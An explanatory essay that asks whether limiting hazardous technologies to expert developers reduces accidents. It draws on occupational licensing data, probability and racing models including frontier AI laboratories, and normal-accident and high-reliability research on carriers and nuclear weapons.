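# Whether restricting high-risk technology to expert developers reduces accidents

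## What does restricting a technology to experts mean, and how is its effect on accidents measured?

Restricting a hazardous technology to experts is a common way to prevent accidents. A government, profession or company decides who is competent to do dangerous work and bars everyone else. Airline pilots and reactor operators need licences, and in many countries a laboratory needs a permit to keep the most dangerous pathogens. Licensing has spread well beyond such work. State governments licensed about 4.5 percent of American workers in the 1950s, and by 2008 some level of government licensed about 29 percent, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics article by Kleiner and Park (2014).

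Supporters of restricting a technology to experts argue that a few well-trained people make fewer mistakes than many untrained ones. Critics answer that a closed group stops noticing its own errors, and that outsiders, ordinary workers and competing teams catch what insiders miss. The same dispute exists in nuclear power, aviation, medicine, pathogen research and software, and now also in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Both sides cite accident records, but these cannot settle much until it is clear what kind of restriction is at issue and what the records count.

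### Four practices under one word

A restriction is a rule or practice that lets only selected people or organisations carry out a hazardous activity. In debate, the word covers at least four practices, and a country or company can adopt any of them without the others.

One way to restrict a technology to experts is to select and train the individuals who work on it. Kleiner and Park describe three grades of this approach. Under registration, people file their names and qualifications with an agency before they start work. Under certification, anyone may do the work, but a public or private body examines those who want proof of their skill. Licensure is the strictest grade and the only one that excludes unqualified people, because it makes it illegal to work for pay without first meeting the government's standards.

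A government may instead limit the number of organisations. The result is concentration, which means that only a few organisations carry out an activity, though cost or secrecy can also cause it. Concentration is easy to confuse with selection because they often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A country can license pilots strictly and let a hundred airlines employ them, and a monopolist can hire people without requiring expertise.

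Limits on who may use a product are separate from limits on who may develop it. A manufacturer may develop a drug privately and then sell it over the counter or only to hospitals. In AI, the least restricted case is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, even if only a few people built it.

The last practice limits who may inspect the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) defines "need to know" as a rule that gives people access only to the information, capabilities and assets necessary for their authorised functions. Besides potential thieves, such a rule can keep out a physicist from the next building who would have spotted a wrong figure.

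The opposite policy, usually called broad participation, is also ambiguous, because it can mean that many people do the work or that many people check it. A country can have one without the other. It could have only two reactor builders but publish every inspection report, or have a thousand laboratories that all exclude outsiders. Evidence that outside checkers find errors is therefore not evidence that more organisations should do the work.

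### Accidents and misuse

An accident is unintended harm from an activity, and misuse is intended harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observe in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that people who worry about misuse look to the motives and access of a malicious person, while people who worry about accidents look to the competence and caution of an engineer. Denying access directly addresses misuse, since nobody can deliberately release a pathogen they cannot obtain. Denying access to prevent accidents assumes either that the people excluded are more careless than those admitted or that there is too much of the activity. A restriction may therefore reduce misuse without changing the accident rate.

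Negligent harm is hard to classify as either accident or misuse. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader took the post's author to mean that negligent but unintended disasters are not accidents. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Intention is the easier criterion to apply, and by that criterion negligent harm is accidental.

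Zwetsloot and Dafoe's more serious objection is that both categories direct attention to the last person in a long causal chain. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Early commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had switched off the emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that more or better engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained. This is only one case, but it shows that an accident can have causes that a test of individual competence would not address.

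A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or shared assumption defeats several supposedly independent safeguards; the IAEA lists design deficiencies, maintenance errors and natural phenomena among the possible causes. If two reviewers each overlook one error in ten and err independently, they will both overlook about one error in a hundred, but the figure may be close to one in ten if they had the same teacher and share the same blind spot. A restriction that admits only people with the same background could therefore lower each person's error rate while making them less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

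### The harm identity

Road-safety researchers have a simple way of keeping the effects of a measure apart. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, writes the expected number of injured people as exposure, times accidents per unit of exposure, times injured people per accident. In general form:

expected harm = amount of activity × accidents per unit of activity × harm per accident

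The equation is true by definition, because the denominators cancel, so it is not evidence about causes. It is useful for keeping the terms separate. The middle term is the accident rate, the number of accidents divided by a measure of activity such as flight hours or reactor years, and the last term is severity. In law and economics, *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) makes a similar distinction between how much care people take and how much they engage in an activity. Drivers who must pay for every accident they are involved in have reason both to drive carefully and to drive less, whereas drivers who pay only when negligent have little reason to drive less.

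The four practices are meant to change different terms. Advocates of selection and training expect a lower accident rate. Kleiner and Park give the argument for electricians: licensing spreads standard procedures, about a tenth of class time goes to health and safety, and the cost of qualifying discourages careless people. They also give the counter-argument that a licensed worker may avoid a safer new technique because it departs from the standard method, and may even risk losing the licence by trying it.

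A cap on the number of organisations is mainly a way to reduce activity, although some supporters also expect weaker competition to lower the accident rate. Limits on users also reduce activity, and they can reduce severity if they keep a product out of the places where its failure would do the most damage. Limits on inspection are meant to prevent theft and misuse, and they do not obviously reduce any term in the equation for accidents. If they change the accident rate at all, they are more likely to raise it, since fewer people are looking for mistakes.

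One safety measure can change several terms at once. Nilsson argues that driving speed affects both the chance of a crash and the injuries that follow, and he complains that researchers seldom study how safety measures affect the amount of traffic. The invented figures below show why all three terms matter.

| | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Accidents per 1,000 operations | 2 | 1 |
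| Expected accidents | 20 | 1 |
| Units of harm per accident | 1 | 50 |
| Expected harm | 20 | 50 |

In this example, experts have half as many accidents per operation, and the total number of accidents falls by 95 percent. Expected harm still rises to two and a half times its former level, because each accident is fifty times as severe. That could happen if the remaining work moved into a few very large plants, or if only the most dangerous projects continued under the rule. The restriction reduces expected harm if the severity of each accident is below 20 units and increases it if the severity is higher. The example shows that a fall in the number or rate of accidents does not by itself establish a fall in harm. It is not evidence that real restrictions behave this way.

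The table also assumes that the other 9,000 operations stop, but some may continue without licensed operators. Carroll and Gaston (1981), in *Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received*, found more electrocutions in areas with stricter licensing of electricians, as Stokes (2014) recounts in *Electrician Licensing In Missouri*. Stokes attributes this to householders doing their own wiring because licensing makes electricians expensive. His piece, written for a policy institute, is critical of licensing, and the correlation could have other causes, but his explanation is plausible. If unlicensed people carry out 4,000 of the lost operations at 5 accidents per 1,000, they will cause 20 accidents, as many as the rule was supposed to prevent.

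Kleiner and Park studied electricians too, from 1992 to 2007, and found no systematic influence of licensing on injury rates, injury severity or death rates. The two results do not contradict each other, because Kleiner and Park counted injuries to people at work and would have missed a householder who died while rewiring a kitchen. Cox and Foster, in a paper for the US Federal Trade Commission on licensing in general, wrote that well-designed rules can protect health and safety but that many do not appear to raise the quality of service.

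### Why accident records mislead

The evidence most often lacks figures for the amount of activity, because work that ends without an accident mostly goes unrecorded. For example, there are reports of laboratory infections without matching figures for hours at the bench. Even a well-documented trade has this problem. The federal injury and death records that Kleiner and Park used did not contain employment figures, so they had to estimate the number of electricians in each state and year from a separate household survey. Their wage sample from that survey held about 11,000 electricians across fifty states and sixteen years, or about 14 per state per year. If the employment estimates rest on similar numbers, those for small states must be rough.

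The answer can also depend on the unit chosen. In the table above, experts have half the accident rate per operation. But if 1,000 organisations do the work under open access and 10 do it under restriction, accidents per organisation rise from 0.02 to 0.1, and a critic could correctly report a fivefold increase.

Employers give experts the hardest tasks, which also distorts comparisons of accident rates. Suppose novices have 2 accidents per 1,000 easy tasks and 20 per 1,000 hard ones, and experts halve both figures. If nine-tenths of the novices' work is easy and nine-tenths of the experts' work is hard, the novices' overall rate is 3.8 per 1,000 and the experts' is 9.1. The experts' overall rate is more than twice as high even though they have half as many accidents per task at each level of difficulty. Comparisons can also exaggerate the benefit of expertise. Where only wealthy organisations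 can obtain a licence, observers may credit expertise for safety that comes from good equipment.

Accident reporting is also uneven. The European Transport Safety Council's *The mathematical relation between collision risk and speed* warns that the share of road collisions police report depends on severity, location and the number of casualties, and that even some fatal collisions go unreported. Restriction can increase or reduce reporting. A licensed profession may have a legal duty to report accidents, which makes it look worse than an unregulated trade where nobody records them. A secret programme may report nothing to outsiders. If one group has 10 accidents and records nine, while another has 30 and records six, the more dangerous group looks safer in the published figures.

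Accident records also use different definitions of an accident. The IAEA counts an unintended event if its potential consequences are not negligible, even if nobody was hurt. Electropedia's *accident* (2017), an entry in the standard vocabulary of electrical engineering, requires actual death, injury, environmental damage or loss of a system or service. Even within the nuclear field, the IAEA points out, an event that its own safety standards class as an accident could be only an "incident" on the 2008 version of the international scale for rating nuclear events.

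The hardest problem is the scarcity of catastrophes. Rare, random events roughly follow the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of m accidents when the expected number is λ:

P(m) = λ^m × e^(−λ) / m!

The restricted system in the table has an average of one accident per period (λ = 1), so the probability of no accidents in a given period is about 37 percent, even though this system has the higher expected harm. A single period is also too short to determine whether the experts are safer per operation. If the restriction had left the rate at 2 per 1,000, there would still be a 41 percent chance of seeing one accident or none in 1,000 operations.

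The effect on catastrophes is even harder to measure because they are so rare. If one industry averages one catastrophe every 1,000 years of operation and another averages one every 10,000, their chances of having none in 500 years are 61 percent and 95 percent. The second industry is ten times safer but only about 1.6 times as likely to have a clean record, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety.

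### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would compare the same tasks, at the same difficulty, using one definition of an accident. Someone other than the operators would check the accident count. The test would measure activity in a way that suits the hazard, include work that the restriction had driven elsewhere, and report total harm as well as the accident rate. It would also change one kind of restriction at a time, because a study in which training, the number of firms and secrecy all change together cannot show which of them affected accidents.

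Measuring the effect of licensing also requires a comparison group. Electricians' injury rate fell by more than 60 percent between 1992 and 2007, while the number of states with state-level licensing rose from 38 to 45, but these figures alone don't show that licensing caused the fall. The steepest drop came in 1996, when the rate halved in a single year. Kleiner and Park record no change that year in either the number of licensing states or the average strictness of their rules. Federal safety standards, which among other things reduced work on live circuits, had come into force between 1993 and 1996. Seven states introduced state licensing from 2000 onwards while others stayed as they were, so researchers can compare the two groups over the same years. This removes at least the influence of nationwide changes.

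When catastrophes are too rare to compare directly, researchers use smaller accidents and near misses instead. ETSC notes that most studies of speed and collision risk use data on serious injuries because fatal collisions are often far too rare. This substitution is reasonable only if minor events turn into disasters at the same rate in each group being compared, and it can fail even in road traffic, where data are plentiful. Nilsson tested a model of how changes in speed affect safety and found that it held for injury accidents, fatal accidents and the number of people injured, but underestimated the effect on the number of deaths.

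## Does having fewer developers lower the total risk?

Catastrophes are too rare for counting them to show whether having fewer developers is safer, so the case for limiting the number of developers relies largely on probability theory and mathematical models of competition. The simplest argument is that each additional developer adds another chance for something to go wrong.

### The chance of at least one accident

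Suppose each of n developers has a probability p of causing an accident in a given year, and that their accidents are independent. One developer gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. All n do so with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one accident) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer has a 1 percent chance of an accident in a year, 30 developers have a 26.0 percent chance of at least one accident and 3 developers have a 3.0 percent chance. Closing 27 of the 30 developers seems to remove almost nine-tenths of the risk.

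The drop from 26.0 to 3.0 percent assumes that nobody takes over the work of the 27 developers who leave. If the three remaining developers take it over, each does ten times as much as before and has a 9.6 percent chance of an accident. The chance that at least one of them has an accident is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26.0 percent, the same as before. Having fewer developers lowers the total risk only if less work is done or the accident rate per task falls. Halving that rate would lower the total risk to 14.0 percent, and cutting it to about a tenth would lower the total to 3.0 percent.

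Having fewer developers might well reduce the amount of dangerous work, because thirty developers pursuing the same product probably repeat many of the same dangerous experiments, and three would repeat fewer. But the developers that remain may be the ones that caused most of the accidents. Even if the three largest accounted for only half of the expected accidents, closing the rest could at most halve the expected number.

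The chance of at least one accident also depends on whether the developers' accidents are independent. In the extreme case, all 30 developers rely on the same faulty component, and in a given year either all of them have an accident or none do. The chance of at least one accident is then 1 percent, however many developers there are. The expected number of accidents is still 0.3 a year, because when accidents do happen, there are 30 in the same year. If a single accident would be ruinous, the chance of at least one is the more important measure. For ordinary accidents, the expected number is more informative, and shared faults do not reduce it.

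### When the most optimistic developer decides

A developer can also cause harm by competently carrying out a project that was a bad idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that this happens too often when several people can each go ahead alone, even if all of them mean well. Those who think the project is harmful hold back, but it still happens if one optimist proceeds. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier who expected a few rabbits to do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants became one of the country's most hated pests.

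In the model behind the "curse", N actors each want to launch a project only if its true value to everyone is positive. Each actor's estimate of that value includes a random error, and the errors are independent and not biased towards optimism or pessimism. Any one actor can launch the project, and its value is the same whoever does. If the project is harmful and each actor has a probability p of thinking it beneficial, the chance that somebody launches it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the same formula as for accidents, except that p is now the probability of a misjudgement instead of an accident.

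If a project has a true value of −1 and errors in judging its value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor mistakes it for a good project 15.9 percent of the time. The table compares actors who each decide alone with actors who follow a majority vote.

| Number of actors | Harmful project goes ahead if anyone can launch it | Harmful project goes ahead if a majority must agree |
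|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 40.4% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 3.1% |

If thirty actors each decide alone, the chance that at least one launches the harmful project is 99.4 percent. Reducing their number to three lowers that chance a good deal, but a joint decision lowers it much more. Five actors who vote launch the project about a fifth as often as a single actor deciding alone. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a better argument for deciding together than for having few developers.

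Bostrom and colleagues propose remedies that don't require anyone to leave the field. Actors can pool their information, vote, or defer to an institution that decides for all of them. If they cannot communicate, each can demand a more favourable estimate before going ahead. When the true values of projects also follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best threshold for that estimate is 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four, rather than zero.

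Giving every actor a veto, however, can block good projects because the most pessimistic person decides. If any one of five people can block a project whose true value is +1, the group rejects it 57.8 percent of the time. All these figures also assume that people's errors are independent. Five developers with the same training and blind spots are hardly more likely than one to launch a harmful project, but a vote among them would hardly help either.

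Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from dissidents whom their contemporaries would have stopped. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes this concession central to its case against the principle. The paper's own answer is that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies suppressed independent action so heavily that some excess of it did good. Both replies are plausible, but neither is supported by a count of cases. Ellsberg's example also concerns disclosure, and a rule about who may start a hazardous project need not restrict who may report on one.

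### Racing to finish first

So far each developer's level of care has been held fixed, but competition can change it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The mathematics applies to any technology with a large reward for finishing first.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects the score more than skimping on safety does. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by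 changing only its own choice.

The effect of adding teams is easiest to see when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of disaster of ε in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n. The gain and the cost balance at

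s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, each expects its own precautions to matter in only one race out of five, so it has less reason to pay for them.

Information about capabilities increases the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has a reason to gamble on lower safety. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level of safety, the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own safety to overtake. A leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 therefore runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. The next table applies the paper's formulas to races with μ = 2.

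| What teams know about capability | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Their own | 33.3% | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% | 45.2% |

Going from five teams to two reduces the risk in every row, but halving the enmity among five teams achieves much of the same reduction. More teams can also be safer. If teams know only their own capability, enmity is 1 and μ is 10, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak. This happens only when skill matters a great deal, in which case the risk is already small.

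The result on information concerns knowledge of who is ahead, so it is not an argument against inspection. Inspectors look for faults, and the model doesn't include any. It also leaves out regulators and learning from accidents. Only the winning team can cause an accident in the model, and extra teams add risk by weakening one another's reasons for caution, whereas in the n-developer formula they add risk because each can have an accident.

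### A model of how fast laboratories go

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan treats speed as the main decision. The paper covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research before the most dangerous stages, but finishing earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them.

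A laboratory accepts another month of delay if the delay removes enough hazard, meaning the monthly risks of catastrophe added together. For N competing laboratories the required reduction is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The first term grows with N because each laboratory counts only one Nth of the hazard it creates. The second term reflects the chance to take the prize from rivals. With three laboratories, the requirement is 8.3 percent a month. If a common rule sets one pace to maximise their joint value, no laboratory gains a lead and the rule accounts for all the hazard, so the requirement is r, or 0.25 percent a month.

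| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan's proposition is that each added laboratory raises the reduction in hazard that every laboratory requires before it will slow down. In the main version of the model, total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of laboratories, so the rising risk in the table comes entirely from incentives. If each laboratory instead brings a fixed hazard of its own, individual laboratories may slow down as others join. Total risk still rises in the calibrated cases, which cover one to five laboratories, but Gan presents this as a numerical result, not a theorem.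 Each added laboratory in Gan's model also brings its own computing power, but Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), whom Gan cites, find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers also shifts effort towards speed.

Under the formula, a single laboratory would go as slowly as several under the common rule, since the formula reduces to r when N = 1. That supports concentration only if one laboratory remains. Two racing laboratories still have a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 6 percent for three under a common rule. If one of the three voluntarily adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk is still 57 percent.

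Another of Gan's propositions concerns open source, which here means that every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. This goes further than releasing an open-weight model. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each one's research advances the frontier for all of them. Each therefore has reason to consider the whole hazard, and they slow to the pace of the common rule. Openness had the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams learned who was ahead but did not gain the leader's knowledge. Real publication would fall short of the ideal because delays restore a head start, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what the others publish.

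Only the 69 months is a result of the model, and the 18 months is an input, so the contrast between them is less of a forecast than it looks. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the number of laboratories from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the 50 percent research share at full speed, the discount rate and the prize's share of the industry's value, and sets the strength of the contest, κ, to the value that makes three laboratories choose that research share. If full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead, the paper's equations give a common-rule period of about 48 months, and the gap in risk between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, or the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes laboratories choose the 50 percent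 share.

Much also depends on whether delay improves safety. In the model, safety knowledge accumulates with time, and each month of it lowers the hazard at every later stage. Without that learning, a slower takeoff only prolongs exposure, and laboratories would have no reason to slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Nobody has measured how fast such knowledge accumulates, so the model can show why competitors might go too fast but not by how much.

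### Work that moves to unlicensed people

In these calculations, developers who lose permission stop working. But if 27 of the original 30 lose it and a third of those 27 carry on anyway at three times the risk, those nine cause an expected 0.27 accidents a year, as many as all 27 did before. The restriction has no benefit if the fraction that carries on, multiplied by how many times riskier their work becomes, is one or more.

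Critics of licensing often cite Carroll and Gaston's 1981 finding on electricians as a case of such displacement. The study compared American states and found that stricter licensing went with fewer electricians, and fewer electricians with more electrocutions. *Does occupational licensing protect the public?*, by the advocacy group Empower Mississippi, adds that shops sold more plumbing supplies per house where there were fewer plumbers. The electrician finding doesn't establish whether householders did the work themselves. The plumbing result bears on that question, but only indirectly, because new building or renovation could also raise sales.

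The comparison of states has serious weaknesses. Rural states may have few electricians and also more electrocutions for unrelated reasons, such as farm machinery near overhead lines. Legislators may tighten licensing because people have died, which would produce the same correlation even if strict licensing did not cause the deaths. A death rate per resident does not show who did the wiring, or whether wiring was involved. The website Living Economics reports that the seven strictest states had up to ten times the national average of accidental electrocutions, but "up to" describes only the worst state, and a few deaths can sharply change the rate in a small state.

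Later research leaves displacement among electricians plausible but unproven, and its size unknown. The 1992–2007 study of electricians' injuries at work does not show what happened to householders. *How does occupational licensing affect US consumers and workers* (2020), a review of the research, found no definitive link between licensing and better service. That is weaker than evidence of no effect, and service quality is not the same as safety. Cox and Foster criticized many rules but declined to conclude that the costs of licensing always exceed its benefits, and recommended judging each proposal separately.

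How far this applies to other technologies depends on what equipment the excluded people would need. A householder can buy cable and a screwdriver, but hardly anyone can build a reactor at home. Where equipment is scarce and expensive, the work is more likely to move to another country than into people's homes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that obeying national law may then only recreate the unilateralist's problem between governments, because the country that views a project most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

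## Can expert organisations run hazardous systems without major accidents?

The calculations so far use an assumed value for a developer's accident rate. People who want to limit a technology to experts assume that a good enough organisation can make that rate very low. Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether it can.

### Perrow's two variables

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that even expert organisations cannot run some systems without major accidents. He developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). The theory classifies systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly they are coupled. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand.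 It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly changes others, which leaves little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because people usually have weeks to sort out a problem. A dam can fail quickly, but engineers know how it would fail, so it counts as tightly coupled but simple. Perrow placed nuclear plants, nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

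In such a system, two or three small faults, each harmless alone, can combine in a way that nobody foresaw. Operators cannot have rehearsed a response, and the damage spreads before they work out what is happening. Perrow called this a system accident, and he considered it "normal" because it follows from the design, even if it happens rarely. He also argued that complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, and he doubted that one organisation could have both.

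Redundancy, the obvious remedy, provides backup devices or people that take over when the first ones fail, but it also adds parts and therefore more interactions. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) retell one of Perrow's examples in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature came loose inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

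Perrow concluded that nobody should build systems of this kind if their accidents would be catastrophic. If he is right, vetting the operators can remove ordinary mistakes, but only a different design can reduce the accidents that remain.

### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, started from the opposite observation, that some hazardous organisations had far fewer accidents than expected. They studied air traffic control, a Californian power company and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and later added the power company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They called these high-reliability organisations.

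Aircraft carriers are the best-known case, and most people would not call their crews experts. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that half the officers changed every year and almost the entire crew changed about every forty months. One senior officer joked that the Navy manned the ship with 20-year-olds, half of whom had never seen an aeroplane close up.

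A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but Rochlin and his co-authors saw it flatten during flight operations. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to halt operations immediately if he saw danger, without asking a superior. Officers might later criticise his judgement, but they did not punish him for a false alarm, and they often congratulated him publicly if he was right. Later writers call this deference to expertise, because the decision passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. It also addressed Perrow's conflict, since senior officers set the goals centrally and left urgent decisions to the people closest to the danger.

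The expertise lay largely in the organisation. Long-serving chief petty officers moved from ship to ship and taught newcomers, and nearly everyone on board was both teaching and learning. The researchers attributed some of the safety to the turnover, because new officers questioned habits that the chiefs then had to defend. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the observers judged that the risks were visibly higher.

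The group saw similar habits elsewhere. La Porte and Paula Consolini described air traffic controllers who gathered behind a busy colleague when traffic grew heavy and watched the screen for conflicts. Paul Schulman found staff at Diablo Canyon who assumed their written procedures were incomplete and kept revising them. *Collective Mind in Organizations* (Weick and Roberts, 1993) attributes the carriers' performance to how carefully crew members fitted their actions to everyone else's.

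These observations only partly support restricting hazardous work to experts. The Navy is strict about who may land a jet on a ship, but the flight deck also relied on very junior people being free to interrupt their superiors. A licence does not create that freedom, and a crew can quickly lose it. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fishing vessel near Hawaii, and nine people died. The sonar operator and another technician had not questioned their captain's actions, although their jobs required it. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter, APSF (2003), describes the boat as going from high to low reliability within hours.

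### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the organisations that controlled American nuclear weapons, where the optimistic theory should do best. They had money, discipline, carefully screened staff and an overwhelming reason to avoid accidents. Their record appeared excellent, but Sagan found evidence of a series of near misses, unknown to the public, in formerly classified archives.

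One near-accident happened during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that sounded at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, and it rang the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

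Sagan devotes a chapter to the 1968 crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber circling there so that, if contact with Thule's missile-warning radar failed, the crew could report whether the radar was still standing. On one flight, cushions stowed near a heating vent caught fire, and the aircraft crashed on the ice with four hydrogen bombs. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Had there been one, or had the bomber hit the radar, commanders could have mistaken the loss of contact for a Soviet attack, the kind of false alarm the flights were meant to prevent.

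*Limits of safety*, a summary of the research, gives three reasons why accidents happen in expert organisations. Extra safety devices in a complex organisation often share hidden faults, failures spread quickly when parts of a system are tightly coupled, and people protecting narrow interests learn too little from accidents and near misses.

Shared faults limit the value of backups. Suppose a barrier fails once in 100 demands, and a shared fault defeats every barrier at once in 1 demand out of 1,000. Two barriers then fail together about 1.1 times in 1,000 demands, and three about 1.0 times. The third barrier therefore cuts the risk by only 9 percent, compared with 99 percent if failures were independent. If people feel safer and run the hazardous operation 10 percent more often, the third barrier brings no benefit.

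Sagan later applied this reasoning to guards at nuclear sites, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). More guards mean more chances of hiring a traitor. Each guard may also leave the work to the others, and managers who feel protected may take greater risks. In *How a System Backfires* (2008), Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including shared faults. As Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, this argument shows that planners should think carefully about the number of guards, not that extra guards bring no benefit.

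No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the near misses Sagan documented could show either that the military was lucky or that its defences were robust. The near misses do show that a clean public record concealed serious failures, and that secrecy kept outsiders from learning about them. Nobody knows how many near misses it takes on average to produce a detonation, so they can't be used to estimate an accident rate.

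### Reliability is not safety

Leveson and colleagues criticise both theories. They argue that if Perrow's two variables determined risk, nuclear weapons and airliners should have high accident rates, and factories and mines low ones. The record is closer to the reverse. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from its accident rate, which would make the theory circular. His defenders can reply that the theory concerns only system accidents, and that a roof collapse in a mine is not one, but that reply limits how many real accidents the theory explains.

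The larger disagreement is over remedies. Leveson and colleagues accept that backups have limits, but Perrow hardly considered other ways to make a system safer, such as replacing a hazardous material, removing needless complexity or loosening the coupling. Air traffic control loosens the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

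The evidence for high reliability is also weaker if the organisations studied ran loosely coupled systems. If air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, its good record does not contradict Perrow, who expected major accidents only where coupling is tight. The same applies to aircraft carriers in peacetime, when commanders can delay or divert aircraft.

Leveson and colleagues also argue that the optimistic researchers confused reliability with safety. A reliable part or person does the required job every time, while a safe system avoids harm, and the two can conflict. NASA often cancelled shuttle launches because of weather or faults, which made the shuttle less reliable but safer. Nuclear commanders face a severe version of this conflict because their weapons must always work on command and never go off otherwise. Sagan calls this the "always/never dilemma", a phrase he takes from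 Peter Feaver.

Roberts's definition of high reliability is also too generous. She counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues object that failure is possible every second in most hazardous work. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation with a catastrophe every day might still count as highly reliable. They prefer to judge safety by accident rates, and say the rate for carrier landings is fairly high compared with many other dangerous activities.

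The technology in these organisations was also stable and well understood. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that the people they studied knew almost everything technical about their work. This is compatible with Rochlin's account of a carrier as an organisation in constant change, because the crew can change quickly while catapults and landing gear change slowly. The distinction matters for newer technologies because sailors can recognise danger on a flight deck only if the Navy has learned from experience what danger looks like.

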